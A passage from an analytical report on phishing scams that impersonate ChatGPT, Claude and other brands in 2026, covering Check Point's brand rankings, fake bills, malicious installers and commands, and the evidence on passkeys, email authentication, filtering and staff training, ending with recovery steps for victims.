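Counts of web domains give more weight to scammers who register many cheap addresses. Mashood and Nabeel found brand names in 114,034 of the malicious domains that attackers had created, and 17% of those contained "whatsapp", whereas Check Point's figure for WhatsApp was 1.4%. The largest batch in the study, registered with one company on 6 February 2026, had 2,168 domains, more than the 2,028 the researchers found for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in five months. The researchers grouped domains only by registrar and date, so the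 batch may not have belonged to a single gang, but one gang with a script could easily register that many.

Domain counts also miss a lot of phishing, because only about a third of the domains in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* contained a brand name. The domain behind the fake ChatGPT bill of May 2026 didn't contain one. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* also looks for the brand in the page's content and in the rest of the address.

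Academic studies of phishing domains are little help with AI services. The brands that Mashood and Nabeel discuss include no AI services. Unit 42's count of domains with AI-related words is more relevant, but it ended in early 2024.

Two collections of phishing can differ widely even when both consist of web pages. *KnowPhish* (2024) compared 29,496 pages from OpenPhish, a phishing feed, with 5,167 that APWG supplied about three years later. The smaller collection covered more brands, 391 against 283. The brands differed substantially between the two, but the mix of industries differed much less. Industries can also vary sharply, as Crane's figures for telecoms show, but a claim that scammers are targeting technology companies is generally safer than a claim about which company ranks tenth.

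### Victims and money

These observers all count attempts, sites or blocked programs. None reports how many people lost money to scammers posing as ChatGPT, or how much they lost. Guardio comes closest to counting victims for any brand. It reported a campaign that took over more than 30,000 Facebook accounts in the spring of 2026. The scammers emailed false policy warnings through a Google service, so the emails passed the standard checks, and then sold the stolen accounts.

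The number of attempts is a poor guide to the money lost. In business email compromise, a scammer poses as a colleague or supplier and asks an employee for money or information. Microsoft detected about 16 million such emails in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about 0.2% of its phishing total. Yet according to APWG, the FBI attributed $2.8 billion of losses in the United States to this fraud in 2024. Interisle quotes an FBI figure of $16.6 billion for cybercrime losses that year, which puts this fraud's share at 17%. The two percentages cover different years and different groups of people, but they are so far apart that a ranking by money lost would probably be very different from one by attempts.

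The FBI totals losses by type of crime and for cybercrime as a whole, but not by the company that scammers imitate, so its figures don't show how much people lose to ChatGPT impersonators. Losses from business email compromise exceeded $3 billion in 2025, but those scams mostly use the names of bosses and suppliers. That category doesn't cover money lost by entering a card number on a fake ChatGPT page.

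Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, are a more promising source, because victims can say which company the scammer claimed to represent. The complaints would still give only a minimum count, because many people never report fraud. A victim of the fake bill may also notice nothing until an unfamiliar charge appears weeks later. By then they may not connect it with ChatGPT, and will probably call their bank rather than the FTC.

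## After the report, August to December 2026

ChatGPT stayed in Check Point's top ten for only one quarter. The company's ranking for July to September, published on 16 October according to Boero's *Microsoft reste l'appât numéro un du phishing* (2026), included no AI service. Microsoft led with 33% of brand phishing attempts, followed by Apple and Google with 8% each, LinkedIn with 6% and Amazon with 4%. Swiss IT Magazine's *Brand Phishing* lists the other five brands as YouTube, Facebook, Dropbox, WhatsApp and Adobe, presumably in order of rank, but doesn't give their shares.

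### A list much like the one from early 2026

The table shows where each brand came in the three rankings for 2026. A dash means the brand was outside the top ten.

| Brand | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| YouTube | 10 | – | 6 |
| Facebook | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Dropbox | 6 | – | 8 |
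| WhatsApp | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Adobe | – | 6 | 10 |
| PayPal | – | 9 | – |
| ChatGPT | – | 10 | – |
| Tesla | 9 | – | – |

The new list has nine of the ten brands that IT-Online printed for January to March, with Adobe replacing Tesla. Adobe, PayPal and ChatGPT all joined the list in the spring, but PayPal and ChatGPT had dropped off three months later. Dropbox and YouTube, which Pogorelec describes as the biggest climbers, had been on the list at the start of the year and missed just one quarter.

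LinkedIn's share, which had risen from 6% to 11.6% in the spring, also fell back to 6%. That drop was five times as large as ChatGPT's entire share had been.

Microsoft's share, 33%, was ten points higher than in the spring but below the 40% of a year earlier, according to Netzwoche's *Phisher geben sich nach wie vor am liebsten als Microsoft aus* (2026). It also rose in the third quarter of 2025, from 25% to 40%, then fell to 22% at the end of that year. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, but another drop this winter wouldn't be surprising.

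### Why ChatGPT dropped out

Microsoft's rise alone can't explain why ChatGPT didn't stay tenth. If scammers had sent more fake Microsoft messages and changed nothing else, ChatGPT's share would have fallen from 1.1% to 0.95%. Every other brand's share would also have shrunk by about 13%, so the order below Microsoft would have stayed the same, with ChatGPT still tenth.

| Brand | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep if only Microsoft attempts had changed | Jul–Sep, actual |
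|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 22.6% | 33% | 33% |
| LinkedIn | 11.6% | 10.0% | 6% |
| Google | 6.7% | 5.8% | 8% |
| Apple | 5.8% | 5.0% | 8% |
| Amazon | 5.2% | 4.5% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 1.1% | 0.95% | outside the top ten |

ChatGPT lost its place because YouTube and Dropbox, which ranked below it in the spring, overtook it in the summer. One took the place PayPal had left, and the other took ChatGPT's.

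PayPal's departure matters because Check Point had compared AI tools with banks in July, and PayPal was the only brand on the list whose accounts hold money. ChatGPT and PayPal dropped off the list together, so ChatGPT's exit doesn't need an explanation specific to AI. The brands near the bottom of the list change often, and Adobe, which stayed on it, fell from sixth to tenth.

ChatGPT's absence from the new list doesn't show whether its share rose or fell. A brand needed about 2% to come tenth in the third quarter of 2025 and about 1% in each of the next three quarters. If Adobe came tenth this time with 1.5%, ChatGPT could have risen to 1.4% and still missed the list, or it could have fallen to almost nothing.

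Even a smaller share wouldn't have to mean fewer fake ChatGPT messages. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), published on 5 November, reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter. If Check Point's total also grew, by more than 22%, and ChatGPT's share fell to 0.9%, scammers would have used its name more often than in the spring. But Microsoft and Check Point see different mail, and a surge late in September would raise the quarter's total by much less than the month's. Scammers may have used ChatGPT's name more, but the two reports together don't show that they did.

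### How the July forecast fared

Check Point predicted in July that AI platforms would keep climbing the list in future quarters. In the first of those quarters, ChatGPT, the only AI platform on the list, dropped off it. The forecast was therefore wrong for that quarter if judged by rank, which is the natural reading of "climbing this list".

One quarter doesn't settle the matter, since Check Point spoke of quarters in the plural. YouTube was tenth at the start of the year, missed the spring list and came back in sixth place, and ChatGPT could also return. But in the July report, Check Point presented ChatGPT's first appearance as a sign of direction, and in the German version, which Mittelstand Cafe carried, called it a trend. Neither that one appearance nor ChatGPT's absence three months later is enough to establish a trend in either direction.

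In October, Check Point's researchers also gave a reason to expect ChatGPT to climb more slowly. Pogorelec reports that they attribute Microsoft's lead to the fact that its logins give access to whole workplaces, while a stolen login for many of the other leading brands mostly opens a personal account. By that reasoning, ChatGPT can't come close to Microsoft as long as most ChatGPT accounts are personal.

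Readers of the October coverage could easily have missed that ChatGPT was no longer in Check Point's top ten. The articles by Pogorelec and Gibson don't mention it. Boero's headline says that scammers now imitate "even AI", and Netzwoche reported that AI platforms were increasingly becoming targets. Both followed Check Point, which had illustrated its ranking with scams that used the names of Claude and Google Antigravity, a platform on which AI agents write software, although neither name was in the top ten.

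Check Point may still be right that scammers are turning to AI brands in general, but the ranking is a poor way to tell, partly because it lists AI services separately and partly because some AI products belong to companies already at the top. A fake Antigravity site, for example, could well count as a Google impersonation. Microsoft and Google together accounted for 41% of attempts, and an unknown share of those may have been scams about their AI products.

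The next ranking should appear in January 2027 if Check Point keeps to its usual timetable. ChatGPT's rank will be a better guide than its share, because a change in Microsoft's numbers alone doesn't affect the rank.

### More fake bills, now for Claude as well

Scammers kept sending fake ChatGPT bills during the quarter in which ChatGPT dropped off the list. On 1 August, Mertens described one such email for the Internet Storm Center, a threat-monitoring service run by the training company SANS. It had arrived the day before and asked only for payment details. Mertens had seen several phishing emails that used the names of AI services, and thought this was clever because so many companies and private users now depend on those services.

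The fake checkout page that MailGuard found also dates from July, so at least two observers saw the scam after the quarter in which ChatGPT ranked tenth. Neither counted the emails, so their findings show that the scam was still in use but not whether it was common enough to keep ChatGPT on the list.

By October, scammers were sending a Claude version of the email. Under the subject line "Payment failed for your Claude account", it said that a €500 charge had been declined and that Anthropic would pause API access and "Claude seats" unless the recipient updated the payment method. The button was labeled "Update payment method", as in the fake ChatGPT bill from May, and led to a process for collecting card details and the account login.

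The amount and the wording suggest that the scammers were targeting businesses. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so a private subscriber would find a €500 bill absurd, but someone who manages Claude for a team might not. Losing API access could also stop any company software that uses Claude, which gives the recipient a stronger reason to hurry than losing a few extra features would.

The login could also be worth more to a thief, because accounts with API access are normally billed by usage, as with the huge bills that Okta's Kirk described. Nobody has reported whether the senders of the Claude email got any logins, or what they did with them.

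Gibson lists the email among campaigns that Check Point observed in the third quarter, but Pogorelec dates it to October and notes that the quarter had already ended. It therefore can't be evidence about the period the ranking covers. If Check Point's products caught it, it will count in the fourth-quarter ranking.

### Fake advertisements and stolen AI accounts

On 7 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials and MFA codes* that scammers were targeting the accounts companies use to buy online advertising. The scammers used the names of the three AI services to get advertisers' passwords and multi-factor authentication codes.

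The makers of the fake ChatGPT extension of March 2023 also targeted Facebook accounts with money for advertising, but they stole session tokens and never needed a code. Scammers who ask for the code have to use it quickly, since most codes expire within minutes. An adversary-in-the-middle page does this automatically, though a person can also do it by hand.

Like the Claude appeal, this campaign is hard to place in a ranking of brands, because anyone counting the advertisements would have to divide them among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

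On 21 August, Help Net Security, where Pogorelec is a staff writer, covered malware posing as AI brands. On 31 August, it covered Claude accounts compromised through an infostealer. Such a compromise need not involve impersonating an AI brand, since the infostealer could be disguised as a film player.

### From stolen passwords to control of the computer

Check Point's main claim in October was that scammers' tactics were changing. Ian van Rensburg, its head of security engineering in Africa, told IT-Online that scammers' aim "is expanding beyond harvesting passwords and payment details" to direct control of devices. Prokerala's *Microsoft accounts for 33 pc of brand phishing attacks in Q3* (2026) opened by reporting that brand phishing had entered "a new phase". Besides the Claude bill, Check Point described three cases, all of which fit its claim.

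The first was a copy of the Google Antigravity website, on a domain registered in September. It showed what looked like the command for installing the program on Linux. This malicious-command lure was well chosen, because programmers often install real tools by pasting a command from the maker's website.

The scammers had hidden the harmful part of the command with Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, the word "install" becomes "aW5zdGFsbA==". Anyone can convert it back with a free tool, so it isn't encryption, but a person glancing at the command can't see what it will do. Once pasted, the command decoded and ran the hidden instruction, which downloaded and ran a script from the scammers' server. From then on, the scammers could run code of their choice on the victim's computer.

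A second site, also registered in September, copied Apple's branding, menus and support pages. It sent visitors to an article called "Boost your Mac using the terminal", which promised better performance to anyone who ran its commands. The shared ChatGPT conversation of December 2025 similarly offered to help Mac owners free disk space. That conversation was on OpenAI's real domain, but the Apple article was on a false one, so visitors who knew how to read a web address had a chance of spotting the fake.

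In the third case, scammers imitated Docusign, a service for signing documents online. The fake sites began to appear in September, and scammers registered more in early October. One showed a document waiting for a signature, then an "Update Required" message saying that the visitor needed a newer "Docusign Reader" to open it. Pressing "Continue" downloaded an installer for FleetDeck.

FleetDeck is a legitimate tool that IT departments use to manage computers remotely, which also makes it useful to an intruder. Security software is less likely to block it than to block an unknown program, and the victim installs it willingly. Check Point inferred from the fake site that somebody wanted unauthorised access to visitors' computers. That seems right, since there is no honest reason to distribute remote-access software as a document reader.

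The phrase "beyond password theft" is slightly misleading, because taking over a device is often a way to steal more passwords at once.

None of the three methods was new. Check Point had already described a fake Adobe Acrobat page that installed ConnectWise, which does the same job as FleetDeck. The Atlas guide of December 2025 and the fake DeepSeek installers of April 2026 were also ways to get malware onto people's computers. Check Point's July report also includes cases of disguised malware, alongside fake bills, shops and login pages. Such scams may have changed in frequency, but checking this would require knowing what proportion of attempts each quarter ended in an installation or a pasted command.

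Four examples can't establish that proportion, especially when a company has picked them to illustrate a point. Even random examples would be weak evidence, because if half of all attempts had always aimed at control of the device, three or more out of four would do so 31% of the time. The dates also weaken any claim about the whole quarter. The Antigravity and Apple sites were registered in its last month, the first Docusign sites appeared that same month, and the Claude email came after the quarter ended.

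In the same quarter, Microsoft saw QR code phishing decline, while phishing pages behind a CAPTCHA, like the fake ChatGPT bill of May, became more common again. Both methods can be used to steal a password or a card number, so these changes don't show whether scammers had begun to prefer devices as targets.

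## Which protections work against these scams

No single protection covers all three scams, because scammers use the fake ChatGPT bill to request a card number, the false Claude appeal probably led to a login page, and the fake DeepSeek installers put malware on the victim's computer.

| Protection | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the site yourself | Fake bills and login pages that arrive as links | Malware already on the computer |
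| Typed code or push approval | Logins with a guessed, reused or leaked password | Adversary-in-the-middle pages, fake payment pages |
| Passkey, with password login turned off | Adversary-in-the-middle pages | Fake payment pages, infostealers |
| Email filtering | Many bulk phishing emails | Search ads, some genuine invitation emails |
| Sender authentication | Emails that forge a real company's domain | Lookalike domains, genuine invitation emails |
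| Takedown | Harm to later visitors | Harm to earlier visitors |
| Limits on what staff may install | Fake installers, unwanted remote-access tools | Fake payment and login pages |

Only three of the seven protections help against the fake bill: opening ChatGPT yourself, email filtering and takedown. The first is free and works however convincing the email looks. Check Point recommends it for anything to do with billing. A subscriber who types chatgpt.com and checks the account settings can see whether a payment has failed without visiting the scammers' page.

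Typing ChatGPT's address into the browser is safer than searching for it. All About Cookies' *The ChatGPT Download Scam That Works Even When You Do Everything Right* describes Google ads that appeared on searches such as "chatgpt download" and led to a fake outage notice. Scammers had published the notice as a shared link on the real chatgpt.com. Someone who typed the address would have landed on the site's front page instead.

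### Why a passkey works where a typed code fails

Check Point also advises turning on multi-factor authentication, "since it remains effective even if a password is compromised". It does protect an account when the thief has only the password, but not when the victim types both the password and the code into an adversary-in-the-middle page, which relays them to the real site.

A passkey replaces the typed secret with a pair of keys, one private and one public, as Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains. It works like this:

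1. When the user creates a passkey, the device keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website. It also records the website's domain.
2. At each login, the website sends a random number, known as a challenge.
3. The browser checks the domain of the open page. If it matches, and the user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key.
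4. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4* describes this kind of login as responding only to the domain name registered beforehand. A fake page has a different domain, so the victim's device won't sign the login challenge, even if the thief's server fetches a genuine one from the real site and passes it on. The victim also has nothing to read out or type, so a persuasive message doesn't help the thief.

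Unlike a passkey, a card number isn't tied to a domain, so it works in any shop. The fake billing page that Microsoft analysed didn't ask for a login, so a ChatGPT passkey or login code offers no protection there. Some banks make cardholders approve online payments, which may stop a thief from using the card later. Check Point's advice on multi-factor authentication would not have helped victims of the only ChatGPT scam in its July report, which was a fake payment page.

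In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, which calls all traditional multi-factor methods, including app codes and push approvals, "inherently phishable". The NCSC rates passkeys at least as secure as traditional methods against every common attack on logins. According to Computer Weekly, the agency no longer recommends passwords where a passkey is available.

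Codes are still much better than a password alone. Bhadauriya (2026), in *The UK's NCSC made the strongest official case for passkeys*, quotes Microsoft figures from the NCSC's paper that attribute 97% of attacks on logins to password guessing and the reuse of leaked passwords, and 0.24% to adversary-in-the-middle phishing. A code stops most of the 97%. But these figures count attempts, and a program can make millions of guesses that nearly all fail, so adversary-in-the-middle pages probably account for more than 0.24% of successful break-ins.

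### What OpenAI offers for ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT users can add an ordinary passkey in the security settings. It becomes the default way to log in, but OpenAI leaves the password available under "Try another method". A fake login page can therefore skip the passkey and ask for the password, and a victim who still has one may type it. For someone with a passkey, an unexpected request for the password is a warning sign.

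OpenAI closed this gap on 30 April 2026 for people who opt in to stricter protection. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) presents a mode meant for people at higher risk, such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents, but open to anyone. The mode accepts only passkeys and physical security keys (small devices that hold a login key). It turns off passwords, as well as login codes and account recovery by email or text. A thief who has taken over a mailbox could otherwise use email recovery to get into ChatGPT.

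The mode also shortens login sessions and emails the owner about new logins. Shorter sessions help against infostealers because a copied session token stops working sooner. They don't prevent the token from being stolen, and a thief can still do a lot before it expires.

The drawback is that users can lock themselves out. OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* says users need at least two login methods and must save a set of recovery keys. After someone enters a recovery key, the account stays locked for 48 hours. If users lose every login method and all the recovery keys, OpenAI support can't restore access. Advanced Account Security isn't available for ChatGPT Enterprise, so companies have to require passkeys through their own login systems.

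Securing a ChatGPT account doesn't protect any other account. The Claude appeal scam probably led victims to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, where they would have needed a passkey for their Microsoft account to be protected.

### What sender authentication proves

SPF and DKIM, the two checks that the fake OpenAI bill of 2024 passed, confirm which domain an email came from. A third check, DMARC, requires the domain in the sender address the recipient sees to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask mail systems to reject messages that fail. According to Rozema and Davis (2025) in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, the three checks together verify that mail arrives unaltered from authorized systems.

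This makes it hard to forge an address at openai.com. But a scammer can set up all three checks for a lookalike or unrelated domain and enter "ChatGPT" as the sender's name, which many mail programs show more prominently than the address.

Recipients can compare the sender's address with the five domains OpenAI lists for its emails: openai.com, mail.openai.com, sales.openai.com, tm.openai.com and c-openai.com. The last is registered separately from openai.com and looks like a domain a scammer would choose, so a careful reader could mistake a genuine email for a fake.

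Even a match doesn't prove that an email is safe. The false invitations to Push Security's staff passed every check because they came from OpenAI's own address at tm.openai.com. Jennings (2026) describes accepting one as a test in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023*. It took a single click and no password to join the attackers' workspace, even in a browser that wasn't logged in to ChatGPT. The attackers had used the name of the company's chief executive and attached a payment card.

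OpenAI's email warned that the inviter's Gmail address didn't match the company's domain, but only in one line of an otherwise normal invitation. Jennings wants platforms to make such warnings more prominent and to check that an organization owns a domain before it can use a company's name. Until they do, the best defence is to ask a colleague through another channel whether the workspace is real. Push Security also set up mail rules to block similar invitations.

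After an incident at its supplier Mixpanel, OpenAI reminded customers that it doesn't request passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. Customers can use that rule to spot some scams, but it doesn't cover the fake bill, which sends people to a web page to enter their card details.

### How long visible flaws will help

Check Point tells readers to look for distorted logos, buttons that don't respond and icons that lead nowhere. A flaw like this is a good reason to leave a page, but the lack of one is little evidence that the page is safe. Check Point describes six cases from the second quarter and mentions a visible flaw in only three: PayPal's distorted logo, Apple's unresponsive sign-in button and Uniqlo's social media icons. It mentions none in the ChatGPT email, which it says looked exactly like an OpenAI notice.

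The dead button is a particularly poor clue. Check Point thinks the button didn't work because the scammers were still testing the page, so they would presumably have fixed it before sending the page to many people. An adversary-in-the-middle page has working buttons because the real site responds to them.

The July report calls distortions left by AI tools "one of the more reliable ways to spot a fake", but also predicts that AI will help scammers produce convincing emails and websites at scale. Distorted logos will probably become rarer as image tools improve, and scammers can copy a logo from the real website without using these tools. People who have learned to rely on distortions may trust a clean copy too readily.

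Rozema and Davis sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology company. Of those who got an easy one, with obvious errors and little connection to their work, 7% clicked. Of those who got a hard one, with few errors and a believable subject, 15% clicked. The hard emails also had more believable subjects, so having fewer errors explains only part of the increase.

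### Whether training helps

Many employers teach staff to spot phishing by sending them harmless imitations and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a method known as embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this method. It analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization.

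The organization randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. After clicking, four groups got lessons that were either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had received. The fifth, a control group, saw only an error page. The test used ten different emails, and everyone received one a month.

Averaged over the ten emails, about 12% of the trained employees clicked, compared with nearly 14% of the control group. The difference of 1.7 percentage points, or roughly one fewer click for every 60 emails, was statistically significant but small next to the differences between emails. Under 2% of employees clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

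More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. The organization also required an annual training course, and employees who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

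The results were more encouraging for an email about a compromised account, which is similar to the false Claude appeal. Only about 1% of trained employees clicked, compared with 3.4% of the control group. But training made no clear difference for the Outlook password email, and none of the ten emails was a fake bill for a private subscription.

Other large studies mostly show that training does little. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training didn't help and could even make people more susceptible. Ho and colleagues report that in a later, smaller study by Lain, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that simply warned of consequences.

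Rozema and Davis ran a newer trial between December 2024 and April 2025. Neither video lessons nor videos with exercises had a significant effect on clicking, which is evidence against a large benefit. But the trial could have missed an effect as small as San Diego's, because its control group had only 462 people. If a tenth of them clicked, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points.

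In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined older records from 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised the risk by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't fully separate the lesson's effect from the click's. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase.

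The main contrary result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which tested over 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with monthly emails during 2024. Anyone who failed had to complete a lesson before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes could explain some or all of the drop. The emails ranged from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of its recipients, so an easier mix later in the year would have lowered the failure rate. Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. But at the study's average failure rate of 5.1%, a person who got five more emails would have a 77% chance of falling for none of them, even if they had learned nothing.

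One test included an email inviting recipients to register for "CorporateGPT". It fooled 0.5% of them. That is probably one person, because only five of the 30 groups received the email, but AI branding evidently did not guarantee success.

Training companies report better results. KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's annual course, said in *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023) that groups tested frequently were better at detecting phishing. It used data from over 60,000 of its customers, but organizations that test often may also differ in other ways. KnowBe4 made the claim before the San Diego results came out, so it wasn't responding to them.

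Small trials of newer methods don't settle the question either. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) compared an AI-based course with a commercial one and with no training, testing 51 students with a multiple-choice quiz. A quiz measures what people know when they are thinking about phishing, and they rarely are when a bill arrives.

Teaching people to report suspicious emails looks more promising than expecting everyone to resist them. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly revealed new campaigns, and that warnings attached to emails worked well. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. An early report lets the company remove the message from other mailboxes.

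### Filters, takedowns and limits on software

The San Diego trial also produced accidental evidence for filtering. The organization had set its Microsoft mail system to let the test emails through. In two of the months, this exemption failed for part of the control group, and the filter quarantined nearly all the test emails sent to them. By comparison, training prevented about one click per 60 emails. Real scammers can adjust their emails until they get through, so the filter would probably do worse against them.

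Filters can also check a link again when someone clicks on it. Microsoft says its software does this because a page may look harmless when the email arrives and become malicious later. This second check suits links like the one in the fake ChatGPT bill, though the button in front of the scammers' forms could still keep an automated scanner from reaching them. Email filters don't protect against scams that begin with a search ad.

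Takedown removes fake pages that are already online. Check Point says its service catches 66% of phishing attacks built on copied pages, and that over 99% of its takedown requests succeed, most within 12 hours. The company doesn't explain how it measured these figures. The 99% covers only pages it asked to have removed. Even if it made a request for every attack it caught, about a third of the attacks built on copied pages would remain.

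Twelve hours is also long enough for a phishing campaign to find victims, and the fake DeepSeek page had its first known victim after about four. Removal can be harder when scammers have broken into an innocent company's website, because the host has to delete the scammers' pages without shutting down the rest of the site. OpenAI decides whether to remove a shared conversation on chatgpt.com.

Users can report a conversation or a GPT (a customized version of the chatbot) from ChatGPT's menus, and OpenAI has a separate form for GPTs that infringe a trademark. OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* lists support@openai.com for reporting suspicious account activity. These channels cover OpenAI's own services, so for a fake billing site elsewhere, it makes sense to contact the site's host or registrar and forward the email to APWG.

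Employers can block many fake installers by allowing only approved programs to run. A rule that only requires a valid signature is weaker, because the fake "Awesome AI" plugin had one. Employers should also block remote-access tools, such as FleetDeck and ConnectWise, that their IT staff don't use. Pasted commands are harder to control, since programmers need to run commands. Removing administrator rights limits the damage, but an infostealer may still be able to copy the user's saved passwords and session tokens.

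### What to do after falling for one

Anyone who has **entered a card number** should call the bank on the number printed on the card, ask it to block the card and dispute any charge they don't recognize. They shouldn't try another card if the page shows an error, as the fake checkout MailGuard described did. Changing the ChatGPT password won't protect the card, but it is necessary if the page also asked for the password.

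**After entering a password**, speed and order both matter. Turning on multi-factor authentication doesn't end existing logins, so OpenAI says to change the password first. For a ChatGPT account, the steps are:

1. Open ChatGPT by typing its address and reset the password.
2. Turn on multi-factor authentication, or preferably a passkey.
3. Choose "Log out of all sessions" in the security settings. This can take up to 30 minutes to reach every device.
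4. Delete any API keys and create new ones, then check for unfamiliar usage.
5. Contact OpenAI's support team.

Anyone who entered a password on a fake page should change it anywhere else they used it. If the page imitated a Microsoft or Google login, they should secure that account first and, if it is a work account, tell their employer at once. The thief may already have a session token, and an administrator can end the account's sessions and look for changes the thief has made.

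**Anyone who has run a scammer's command or fake installer** should disconnect the computer from the internet and stop using it for logins. They should use a different, clean device to change their passwords and end active sessions, starting with email, because an infostealer on the original computer could capture the new passwords too. They should also use the clean device to move any cryptocurrency from a wallet kept on that computer to a new wallet with a new recovery phrase. If it is a work computer, the IT department should handle the rest, as it may need the evidence. If it is a home computer, the safest course is to erase it and reinstall its system, since deleting the downloaded file may leave behind a program like the one that restarted AMOS.
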